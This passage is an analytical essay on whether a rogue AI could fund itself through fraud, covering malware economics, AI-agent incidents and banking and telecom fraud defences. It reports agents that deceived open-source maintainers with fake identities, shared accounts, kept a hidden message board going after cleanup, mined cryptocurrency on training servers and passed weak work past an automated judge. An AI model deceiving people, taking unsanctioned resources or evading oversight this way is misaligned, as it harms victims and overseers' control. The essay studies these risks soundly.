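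Without that kind of money, the AI would have to improve itself cheaply or fall behind as developers released better models. Banks and cloud providers would presumably use some of those models to find it. The AI could still do damage without matching the leading developers. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-sustaining agents could have a large effect because they would be hard to shut down. A population of agents that funded itself through fraud would also keep taking money from people for as long as it survived.

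## Botnets, cryptojacking and ransomware before generative AI

Criminals were using software to take money and computing power from victims long before generative AI. Their malware, meaning programs that harm or hijack a computer, has infected hundreds of thousands of machines at a time. Some of it earned far more in a day than the $480 it would cost to rent a server for a large model. These programs had little or no intelligence, so their record is a good test of whether a rogue AI would need much intelligence to fund itself. The tasks that criminals still did by hand suggest where such an AI might get stuck.

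### GameOver Zeus

A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. The operator first has to get malware onto the machines, for example through an infected email attachment or an unpatched software flaw. The machines then connect to the operator's system for instructions. The operator also needs a way to make money from the machines, such as stealing passwords, sending spam or renting them to other criminals.

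GameOver Zeus, which appeared around September 2011, stole banking passwords. The gang behind it used the passwords to send or redirect wire transfers to overseas accounts it controlled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* gives estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers and more than $100 million in losses.

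The first version of Zeus received commands from central servers, which police could seize. GameOver Zeus passed commands between infected machines instead. According to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), ordinary machines exchanged lists of other infected machines, while a smaller group of "proxy" machines relayed commands and collected the stolen data. Different operators could also use separate parts of the botnet for different jobs.

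All this ran automatically, but only after people had set it up. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, describe how criminals originally bought Zeus for several thousand dollars a copy, then bought or wrote separate settings for each bank they targeted. After the code leaked, nobody needed to buy it, so sellers began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for people who couldn't do so themselves.

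The operation to take down the GameOver Zeus botnet began on 30 May 2014, after months of technical and legal preparation, according to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014). Police forces in more than ten countries took part. The infected computers kept requesting instructions, but American courts allowed the FBI to redirect those requests to substitute servers, so the gang no longer received them. Prosecutors also charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet.

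### Mining on other people's machines

Unlike GameOver Zeus, cryptojacking (using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency) doesn't require bank accounts to receive stolen money. In mining, computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner receives new coins. Bitcoin mining requires specialised chips, but the designers of another currency, Monero, chose a puzzle that ordinary processors can handle. Miners usually join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the reward.

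Cryptojacking doesn't require the victim to believe a lie or approve a payment, and the victim may notice only a slow computer or a higher electricity bill. The mined coins go straight to the criminal's wallet. The cryptocurrency Monero also hides its users' transactions, so the criminal has little to launder.

The mining botnet Smominru had infected more than 526,000 Windows machines by early 2018, most of them probably servers. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* estimates that it had mined about 8,900 Monero, then worth $2.8 million to $3.6 million, and was earning about $8,500 a day, enough to rent 17 of the $480 servers. Hijacked home and office computers are very bad at running a large model, but mining on them can earn money for better hardware.

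Each machine in the Smominru botnet earned about 1.6 cents a day, or $6 a year. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Talos estimated 1,000 hijacked machines could earn $90,000 a year, which is 15 times as much per machine. Talos also suggested that a botnet of millions of machines could theoretically make over $100 million a year, which seems optimistic given Smominru's earnings.

When Proofpoint asked the mining pool used by the Smominru botnet to ban the operators' wallet address, the pool took several days to respond. The operators then registered new internet domains and began mining to another address in the same pool. They recovered about two-thirds of their mining power and seem to have lost control of the machines that had supplied the rest.

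The company Coinhive provided a script that website owners could add to their pages so that visitors' browsers mined Monero while the page was open. Coinhive kept 30 per cent of the proceeds. The service was legal, and one version asked visitors for permission. But many sites used the script secretly, and hackers added it to other people's sites. Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2018), in *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild*, found mining scripts on about one in 500 of the million most popular websites.

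*Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) estimated Coinhive's size from its share of Monero mining rewards. The Monero network was making about 462 million guesses a second and Coinhive was earning 1.18 per cent of the rewards, so its users' browsers must have been making about 5.5 million guesses a second. A browser can make 20 to 100 guesses a second, so roughly 58,000 to 292,000 browsers were mining at any moment. Together they earned about $150,000 a month, or between 50 cents and $2.60 per browser.

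Coinhive closed in March 2019, saying that the service was no longer "economically viable". Monero had lost up to 85 per cent of its value in a year, and a change to the currency's software had also reduced profits. Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, rechecked 2,770 websites that had been mining before the closure and found only 24 still doing so. About 300 were still trying to load a script from Coinhive's defunct servers. Most of these sites had not been switched to another mining service, which was easy but required someone to do it.

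Mining malware had a similar weakness. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, traced about $58 million in earnings to 2,235 campaigns, which they identified by shared wallets, servers and code. Monero's developers changed its mining algorithm three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and every miner needed new software each time. After the first change, 28 per cent of the campaigns were still earning, falling to 11 per cent after the second and 3.5 per cent after the third.

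Some of those campaigns may have ended because Monero's price fell, and a few operators may have updated their software after the study finished. The outdated malware kept using victims' processors to solve the old puzzle, which no longer earned anything. Of the 15 campaigns that had mined over 10,000 Monero, a third were still earning after the second change, compared with 9 per cent of the smallest. That may be because their operators put more work into them, though campaigns that last longer also have more time to earn.

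### WannaCry and Cryptolocker

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, was also a worm, so it spread between computers without anyone opening an attachment. It infected at least 300,000 PCs, according to Tom's Hardware's *WannaCry Attackers Empty Their Bitcoin Wallets With Roughly $145,000 Inside*, and forced some British hospitals to turn away emergency patients.

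WannaCry's attackers demanded $300 to $600 per computer, but Bitdefender reports only 345 payments, about one for every 870 infected machines. All victims paid into the same three wallets, which made it hard to match a payment to a computer and send the right key. Quartz reports that the attackers left the money, about $140,000, untouched for 12 weeks, probably because police were watching the wallets.

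Smominru spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It infected less than twice as many machines but earned at least 20 times as much, in part because it mined cryptocurrency on those machines and didn't depend on victims choosing to pay a ransom.

But ransomware didn't always need skilled negotiators. Cryptolocker, which the GameOver Zeus botnet helped distribute, typically demanded a few hundred dollars. The US Department of Justice cites an estimate that it collected more than $27 million in its first two months. At $700 each, that would be about 38,600 payments, or one for every six computers it had infected by April 2014. That rate seems high, so the true total may be lower, but Cryptolocker probably still collected far more than WannaCry.

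| Malware | Infected machines | Money | Money per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | Over $100 million in losses | About $100 to $200 |
| Cryptolocker | Over 234,000 | Over $27 million in two months | About $115 |
| Smominru | Over 526,000 | $2.8 million to $3.6 million | About $5 to $7 |
| WannaCry | At least 300,000 | About $140,000 | Less than 50 cents |

These amounts cover different periods, and the GameOver Zeus figure is what victims lost, not what the gang kept. But the differences are large enough to show that income depended much less on the number of infected machines than on what happened after the infection.

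### Conti's payroll

Later ransomware gangs put much more human work into each victim. Conti, one of the largest, attacked thousands of organisations, including hospitals. A Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal chats in February 2022, and Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used them in *Money Over Morals* to reconstruct how the gang worked.

The Conti ransomware gang was organised much like an ordinary software company. One manager's budget listed 81 people at a total of $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. They included programmers, 16 reverse engineers and a four-person team that gathered intelligence from public sources. Other members of the gang recruited staff, negotiated with victims or broke into companies' networks. "Affiliates", who worked on commission, carried out many of the attacks and kept most of each ransom. Conti most often took 20 per cent.

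Gray and colleagues traced about $78 million in ransom payments to Conti and $31 million in expenses, at least 70 per cent of which went on salaries. If Conti kept a fifth of the ransoms, its share would have been under $16 million, about half of what it spent. The researchers probably found only part of its income, as they acknowledge. Chainalysis estimated that Conti took in $180 million in 2021 alone.

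Some of Conti's employees didn't know who they were working for. Recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites and gave vague or false descriptions of the work, and staff wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and could communicate only through encrypted chat. This is evidence that an AI could hire people without their finding out what it was. But Conti's employees had human managers who answered their questions, approved expenses and followed up on unfinished work.

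The gang also depended on accounts registered in someone's name. Much of the money from the wallets in the leaked chats went to exchanges that check their customers' identities, including $4.3 million to the American exchange Gemini. Conti's staff presumably needed ordinary money for living expenses, but an AI that could buy computing power directly with cryptocurrency wouldn't need to use these exchanges.

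Ransomware is still a large business. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, down 8 per cent from $892 million in 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to rise, perhaps above $900 million, as it identifies more payments. Such totals are probably too low because, as Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, blockchain analysts count only what they can firmly attribute to crime.

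The number of ransomware victims rose by 50 per cent in 2025, but the share who paid fell from 63 to 29 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Attackers therefore broke into more organisations without making more money. An AI that was very good at hacking would face the same problem if it relied on ransoms, unless it was also better at making victims pay.

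### The jobs that software didn't do

Software took over the spreading of malware early on, but people kept most of the work that followed.

| Job | What software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Infect machines | WannaCry spread by itself | Conti's affiliates broke into companies' networks |
| Get something of value | Smominru mined coins, and GameOver Zeus captured passwords | Conti's negotiators bargained with victims |
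| Receive and launder money | Mining pools paid coins into wallets | Gangs arranged bank accounts and cashed out cryptocurrency |
| Recover from a takedown | Machines in GameOver Zeus shared lists of other machines | Smominru's operators registered domains and changed wallets |
| Reinvest | WannaCry used infected machines to infect others | Conti's managers paid for staff and tools |

Much of the human work was dull. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran "booters", services that knock websites or online gamers offline for a fee. The operators spent most of their time on maintenance and customer support. A booter might need dozens of rented servers, and someone had to move everything whenever a hosting company shut the servers down. Few competent people wanted this job, and a service could quickly lose its customers when its server manager got bored and left.

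Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because they can't easily automate cashing out or this kind of administration. They describe a possible "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", software that would let one person run what now takes several specialists. They analysed discussions on underground forums and chat channels and found little sign that AI had transformed cybercrime so far. It had made the most difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and manipulating search results.

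### Was intelligence the bottleneck?

One reading of this history is that a program doesn't need to be intelligent to acquire resources. Smominru took over half a million machines and earned millions of dollars with software that couldn't understand language. WannaCry met the persistence condition for a while, since new copies appeared faster than defenders removed them. Each copy cost almost nothing to start because the victim supplied the computer, whereas an AI that rented its servers might need $20,000 for each new copy.

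On this reading, a rogue AI that took resources the same way would be a new version of a familiar problem. Its intelligence might not help it much, because defenders don't need to outwit the software to patch the flaw, ban the wallet or redirect the traffic.

On the other reading, these programs acquired resources only while their owners maintained them. WannaCry could use infected computers to find more victims, but it couldn't spend the $140,000 it collected. Most mining malware stopped earning when Monero changed, and Smominru's operators, not the software, found a way around the ban. None of these programs could detect that its income had stopped, work out why and respond.

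The second reading fits the evidence better. Intelligence was the bottleneck in keeping the income going when something changed, though not in infecting machines. Old malware is therefore a poor guide to what an AI agent could do, because AI agents have since become much better at many of the jobs the malware's owners did by hand. Updating mining software, registering a domain, renting a server and bargaining over chat can all be done on a computer. Holding a bank account in a real person's name is different, and the history of malware gives no reason to think an AI would find that easy.

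Hughes and colleagues doubt that an AI could escape human control and take over computers and money, and say that such scenarios "seem to be science fiction". That is too dismissive now that models tested by Air and colleagues have broken into test machines and copied themselves onto them. The forum data from Hughes and colleagues is good evidence about what human criminals do with AI, but it is weak evidence about an agent working alone. Criminals already had cheap, ready-made scripts and people to help them, so they had less reason to let a model run the whole operation.

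Mining would probably be the easiest of the older crimes for an AI to run without human partners, because it doesn't require persuading victims or trusting money mules. An Alibaba-affiliated AI agent has already mined cryptocurrency, but running a botnet would be much harder. An AI would have to find machines to infect, keep its software up to date and replace its wallets and domains as defenders blocked them. It would also have to earn enough from mining, and Coinhive's closure shows that a fall in a coin's price can quickly end that income, even for a business run by competent people.

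## What AI agents have done without a human operator

Unusually, the agent from the Alibaba-affiliated team had no criminal behind it. In the fraud cases, people used software to get money. A few agents have now deceived strangers, taken computing power or tried to earn a living without a human operator. These cases are closer to a rogue AI than any scam is, but there are very few of them, and people still gave each agent a task and a machine to run on.

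### Fake reviewers for malicious code

In July 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model spent about a day and a half trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but its maintainers decide whether to accept them. The agent was supposed to be solving a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set the exercise to measure models' hacking ability.

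AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces a more detailed diagram of the events from the institute's technical report. The agent had apparently picked the project by mistake, thinking it was related to the exercise. It emailed both maintainers under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, posted a favourable review from a second account, and then thanked that account for its "independent verification". It had planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that the two accounts wouldn't look coordinated.

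The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the agents' actions.

AISI gave the agent a goal, but nobody told it to deceive anyone. The agent came up with deception as a way to reach the goal, so the case is some evidence of a propensity to deceive, which the fraud cases hardly provide.

The maintainer's refusal doesn't show that ordinary targets of fraud would also refuse. Maintainers check strangers' code as part of their job, but few people have practice at checking whether a caller is really from their bank.

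AISI ran its exercises 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of 21 per cent (nine of 43 runs) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long campaign against one project and the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts.

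Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate. If copies of a rogue AI shared accounts in this way, any copies left running after a takedown could keep using the accounts.

### How much the test explains

AISI made some of this behaviour much easier. It gave the agents access to the open internet, so they could reach real people without breaking out of anything. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which ordinary customers can't do, and didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

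In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond what the testers intended. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But some agents acted this way even with the right instructions, so the faulty prompts can't fully explain it.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise, though AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. If the agent did believe that, the case is weaker evidence that it would knowingly harm someone. It is still evidence of danger, because an agent could take a pensioner's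 savings while believing the pensioner was part of an exercise.

Outside experts disagree about how to interpret the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies AI scheming, puts more weight on the agents' choices. Agents from several developers have repeatedly taken routes that nobody authorised, even though the developers stand to gain billions from preventing it. Hobbhahn thinks this suggests the behaviour is hard to remove, though he says the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

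Mitchell is right that the goal and the permissions came from people, and tricking people is a standard part of hacking. But her explanation is less reassuring about whether an AI might fund itself by fraud. An agent given a wallet, open internet access and an instruction to cover its own costs would also have a hard goal, and perhaps nobody would have told it which methods are off limits. On Mitchell's account, the person who launched it would be responsible for any fraud, but the victims would still lose their money.

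AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. It planned an independent review by METR and is changing how it monitors tests. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the security team didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July. It then stopped every run within about an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this incident and several others.

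Another case bears on the last of the eight steps, avoiding shutdown. OpenAI researchers told a security conference in August that agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had turned one of OpenAI's internal systems into a message board. The agents used it for weeks to share passwords and divide up work. OpenAI rebuilt the system, cancelled the passwords and deleted the board, but the agents set up another by a different method and carried on. OpenAI could still have shut the agents down, because it controlled the machines they ran on. A company renting servers to a rogue AI could also shut it down, but only on that company's own machines.

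### Mining on the training servers

The agent that mined cryptocurrency is called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces it, is mostly about training agents for software work. It describes the mining in a short passage on safety, which attracted little attention until Axios reported on it in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever leads to success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside hacker. But the alerts came back at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared their times with the training records. The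 suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone outside control the machine. The researchers also saw it divert graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. None of the tasks required either action, and no prompt had mentioned them. The team later added training examples meant to teach the model to avoid such behaviour.

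This is the clearest case of an agent taking resources that nobody had offered it, but the public evidence is limited. In their account of the incident, the researchers don't say how many times the agent mined, how much it earned or whose wallet received the coins, and they don't include the logs. The logs would probably show whether the agent set up the mining itself, as the researchers evidently believe, or ran someone else's code with a miner hidden in it. Axios reported that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its request for comment.

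The researchers call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training. But it is hard to see how mining would have helped ROME reach its goal, because coins don't help a program pass its tests, and the mining took processors away from training. ROME had learned from about a million public code repositories and records of people working at a command line. Some of that material may well have involved mining, in which case the agent could have been repeating something it had seen, even if it had no use for the money.

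If ROME had been trying to acquire the coins, it would have needed to store the wallet's keys somewhere and find them again, because agents in training normally start each attempt with no memory of the last one. Nothing in the published account suggests that it did. The phrase "freed itself" in the Axios headline is also an overstatement, since the researchers describe a connection to an outside computer and don't report that the model moved there.

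ROME already had computing power and used it for cryptocurrency mining, whereas an AI that made money through fraud would still have to buy computing power. Mining on someone else's machines lasts only until the owner notices, and ordinary network security was enough to catch ROME, as it was at AISI. Fraud might be harder to spot this way, because messages to a victim look much like any other messages, while mining traffic has a recognisable pattern.

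### Agents told to pay their own way

To test whether an agent can fund itself, some people have given one a budget and told it to earn more. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the blog samiopenlife, reports the income and spending of an agent called Sami, apparently in the agent's own words. Sami cost $30 a day to run, the same as the cheapest agent in the budgets for a self-funding AI. It earned $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client, and nothing in the rest of the 79 days.

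Sami tried five other ways of finding readers or work, and all had failed by the fortieth day. Dev.to, a site for programmers, banned it after it had written there for about a month. Zenn, a Japanese site, suspended its account, and Qiita limited how often it could post. It lost every bid on NEAR Agent Market, where agents compete for jobs, and got no work from a listing on a similar service called ClawGig. Neither dev.to nor Zenn gave a reason for shutting Sami out. They may have objected to its being an AI, to how much it posted or to something else. Sami now sells a $5 collection of essays and asks readers for support.

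The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it is probably the budget rather than the actual bill. Nobody outside the project seems to have checked the accounts, and the post is also a request for money.

A better-documented experiment appears in a funding request on Manifund, a website where people seek donations for projects. In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent a server, $21.50 in the stablecoin USDC and the job of paying for itself. After a month the agent had earned $1.11, bringing its wallet to 22.61 USDC, a balance anyone can check. The developer estimated that the server cost $10 a day. The request says the earnings fell short by a factor of 125, but $300 of costs divided by $1.11 is about 270.

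The agent entered 50 contests for paid tasks, had no entry rejected, and won two, one of them against 128 people, so it wasn't obviously bad at the work. All its income came from tasks humans posted, and it sold nothing to other agents. To find out why, the developer counted the buyers on the payment system x402. A directory of x402 services had 15,155 listings, which together took in about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift card seller received 68 per cent of that, and the median listing took in two cents a month. On another marketplace, 290 agents offered their services and none had ever won a contract.

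Even if an agent captured the whole $32,000, it could cover the costs of only about 107 agents at $10 a day each, or 34 without the gift cards. Honest agents selling to other agents would therefore have run out of customers almost at once, however skilled they were.

These results come from two agents, and the developer on Manifund admits that one agent can't show whether agents in general are unable to earn a living or this one isn't good enough. The results also conflict with the earnings of the blogging agent, which took in about $200 in a week, an amount that would have nearly covered Sami's costs. All three are single cases that somebody chose to publish.

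These cases are weak evidence about fraud in particular, because both agents mainly lacked customers, and a fraudster doesn't need anyone to want an AI's work. The closed accounts are more relevant, because scammers also depend on accounts. A dishonest agent could pretend to be a person, as the one in AISI's test did, but it would give platforms more reason to remove it.

Neither account mentions its agent doing anything dishonest when honest work didn't pay. Qu and colleagues thought that an agent built to maximise revenue might drift into crime, and both of these agents had an obvious financial reason to. Two cases are too few to conclude much from, particularly as one account comes from the agent itself and the other was drafted with its agent's help.

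### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is a larger test of whether agents could earn money honestly, though they don't have to find customers. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with an average cost of $633. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

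| When | Best performer | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure comes from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which takes it from comparisons that Anthropic published alongside the new model. The next best models in those comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each completed about 21 per cent.

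Better models account for only part of the rise. In 2025 the testers let an agent spend at most $30 on each project, but by July they allowed $150 for Fable 5 and had added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for improvement.

Those budgets allow a rough estimate of whether the work would be profitable. If every attempt cost the full $150, an agent would have to complete 24 per cent of projects to break even at the average price of $633. Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent, so it would have brought in about $100 per attempt and lost money. Fable 5.2 would bring in about $261. These estimates assume that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer.

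The average depends heavily on a few expensive projects. At the median price of $200, an agent spending $150 per attempt would need a success rate of 75 per cent to break even. It could do better by choosing work that suits it, and many attempts probably cost less than the limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced lower prices than those of the previous models. However, clients might pay an unknown agent less than they paid an experienced freelancer, and rejected work would soon damage its reputation.

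The test leaves out much of what running a business involves. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. Agents also don't have to find the client, agree on a price or collect the money. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in tests like this are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

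The exclusion matters even more for fraud, because a scam consists almost entirely of contact with the person who pays. The index can show that an agent might earn money honestly, but evidence that it could persuade a stranger to pay has to come from the controlled persuasion trials.

In one project, GPT-5.5 did something close to cheating. A client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was bare and misshapen. Human judges could see this by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. The Center doesn't say that the model meant to mislead anyone, but a client who left the checking to software might have paid for nearly three times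 as many projects as human judges would have accepted.

### How far each agent got

None of these cases shows an unsupervised agent completing a fraud. Each covers only a small part of the eight steps.

| Case | What the agent did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test | Found targets, made contact and tried to win trust | A request for money; the maintainer also refused what it did ask for |
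| ROME | Took computing power without paying for it | Any victim or payment, and any sign that it could spend the coins |
| Sami | Found one client and earned $50 honestly | Enough work, and accounts that stayed open |
| Agent described on Manifund | Received small payments into a wallet | Enough income to pay for its server |
| Agents in the Remote Labor Index | Did work that a client might pay for | Clients and payments |

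Of the steps missing from these cases, asking for money is probably the easiest for an agent to add. In a controlled trial, a model raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, and an agent that would invent a code reviewer could presumably also pose as a victim's grandson.

Having an agent also pay for its own computing power looks harder. The agent on Manifund had its own wallet, and some cloud services take cryptocurrency, but its developer still paid for the server. With $22.61, the agent could have covered about two days of server time.

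## Defences against impersonation fraud and how they adapt

An AI agent that persuaded a stranger to pay would still need the payment to go through. Companies, phone networks and banks have ways to stop it, some before the victim sends anything and some afterwards. Many of these defences are older than convincing voice clones, and the best ones don't depend on anyone noticing that a voice or face is fake.

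### Checks inside the company

The simplest check is a call-back, in which an employee who receives an unusual payment instruction rings the supposed sender on a number the company already has. A cloned voice is little use against this, because the real executive answers the phone. At Arup, no real colleague got such a call until the money had gone. Many companies also make a second employee approve large payments, but this is weaker if the thieves have deceived both employees or if the second simply trusts the first.

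In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive then got a phone call in a voice that reproduced Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using an unfamiliar number because the deal was confidential, and asked for help with a currency transaction. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) attributes this account to unnamed people.

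The question worked because it tested what the caller knew, so a better voice clone wouldn't have helped him answer it, though reading Vigna's messages perhaps would have. But the executive asked it only after the voice had made him suspicious, and a better clone might have prevented that. As clones improve, they will weaken checks that employees make only when something feels wrong, but not compulsory call-backs.

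Two months earlier, thieves had impersonated Mark Read, the chief executive of the advertising group WPP, in a Microsoft Teams meeting, using his photo and a clone of his voice. They wanted the head of a WPP agency to set up a new business, which would have needed money. WPP credited "the vigilance of our people", according to AdNews' *A fake WPP CEO calls a meeting and almost gets away with it* (2024), but that doesn't explain what exposed the fraud.

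Vigilance is hard to rely on. On 12 March 2025 the Singapore police published a *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025), with screenshots showing signs of faked audio and video. Twelve days later, thieves contacted the finance director in Singapore who later paid them US$499,000 after a faked Zoom call.

### Caller authentication and the robocall ruling

Thieves can also spoof a call, making it appear to come from a number the victim trusts. American phone companies counter spoofing with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed token containing the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. The grade indicates how much the company knows about its customer and the customer's right to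 use that number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call.

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, and some phone companies are exempt or grade calls too generously. In May 2026 the FCC proposed removing exemptions, tightening the conditions for each grade, and making phone companies vet the companies that pass calls to them more closely. Even without these gaps, STIR/SHAKEN would authenticate only the number. A scammer could still explain away an unfamiliar number, as the Ferrari caller did, or as someone posing as a grandson could by claiming to have borrowed a phone.

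In February 2024, soon after the robocalls in President Biden's cloned voice, the FCC ruled that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls also cover AI-generated ones. Telemarketers need the recipient's written consent to use such a voice, even if a live person is controlling it, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The ruling doesn't ban all AI voices in robocalls, as the legal site JD Supra points out, although the FCC announced that it had made them illegal. It makes it easier to penalize callers whom the authorities can find. Someone already committing fraud has little reason to worry about a consent rule, and a rogue AI would have even less.

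### Matching the name to the account

British banks used to send a transfer to whatever account number the customer typed, without checking the name. A service called Confirmation of Payee now compares the name entered with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. If a thief emails an accountant new bank details for a regular supplier, the accountant types the supplier's name and gets a warning, because the account belongs to a money mule.

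The check doesn't help if the victim intends to pay the account's owner, as in most investment and romance scams. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, distinguishes between payments that thieves divert from a genuine recipient and payments to a recipient who turns out to be dishonest.

| Type of scam | Who the victim means to pay | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
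|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake chief executive | A genuine recipient | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Fake police or bank staff | A genuine recipient | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | A genuine recipient | £77.5m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| False invoice | A genuine recipient | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| Investment | The scammer | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Romance | The scammer | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
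| Purchase | The scammer | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Advance fee | The scammer | £32.1m | £35.3m | £58.4m |

Losses from diverted payments fell by 13 per cent in 2025, while losses to dishonest recipients rose by 35 per cent. A cloned voice or face should help most with diverting payments, yet those losses fell while cloning was becoming cheap. UK Finance attributes the decline mainly to publicity and to checks and warnings during the payment. It represents the banks that run those checks, but its explanation fits the pattern well.

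The loss figure for fake chief executives comes from only 197 cases, and one theft the size of Arup's (about £20 million) would have more than quadrupled it. The number of cases is a steadier measure, and it has fallen every year since 2021, when there were 461. However, UK Finance counts only successful frauds, so thieves may have made more attempts but failed more often.

A thief can also get past a check that compares the payee's name with the name on the account by using an account with a matching name. Evaldas Rimasauskas, who billed Google and Facebook through a company with the same name as their supplier, would probably have passed such a check.

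### Delays and holds

Banks also score payments for risk and may hold a suspicious one while someone contacts the customer. Part of that person's job is to persuade the customer, which British payment firms described as "breaking the spell" in interviews for Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK's payments regulator.

The bank that receives the money can also help stop a scam. In May 2025 a woman in Singapore sent more than S$49,000 to an account at MariBank after a fake officer threatened her with 60 days' detention. MariBank flagged the payment and alerted the police, who talked to her until she accepted that it was a scam. They recovered the money and prevented the loss of about S$100,000 more, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Swift Intervention By Anti-Scam Centre And MariBank* (2025).

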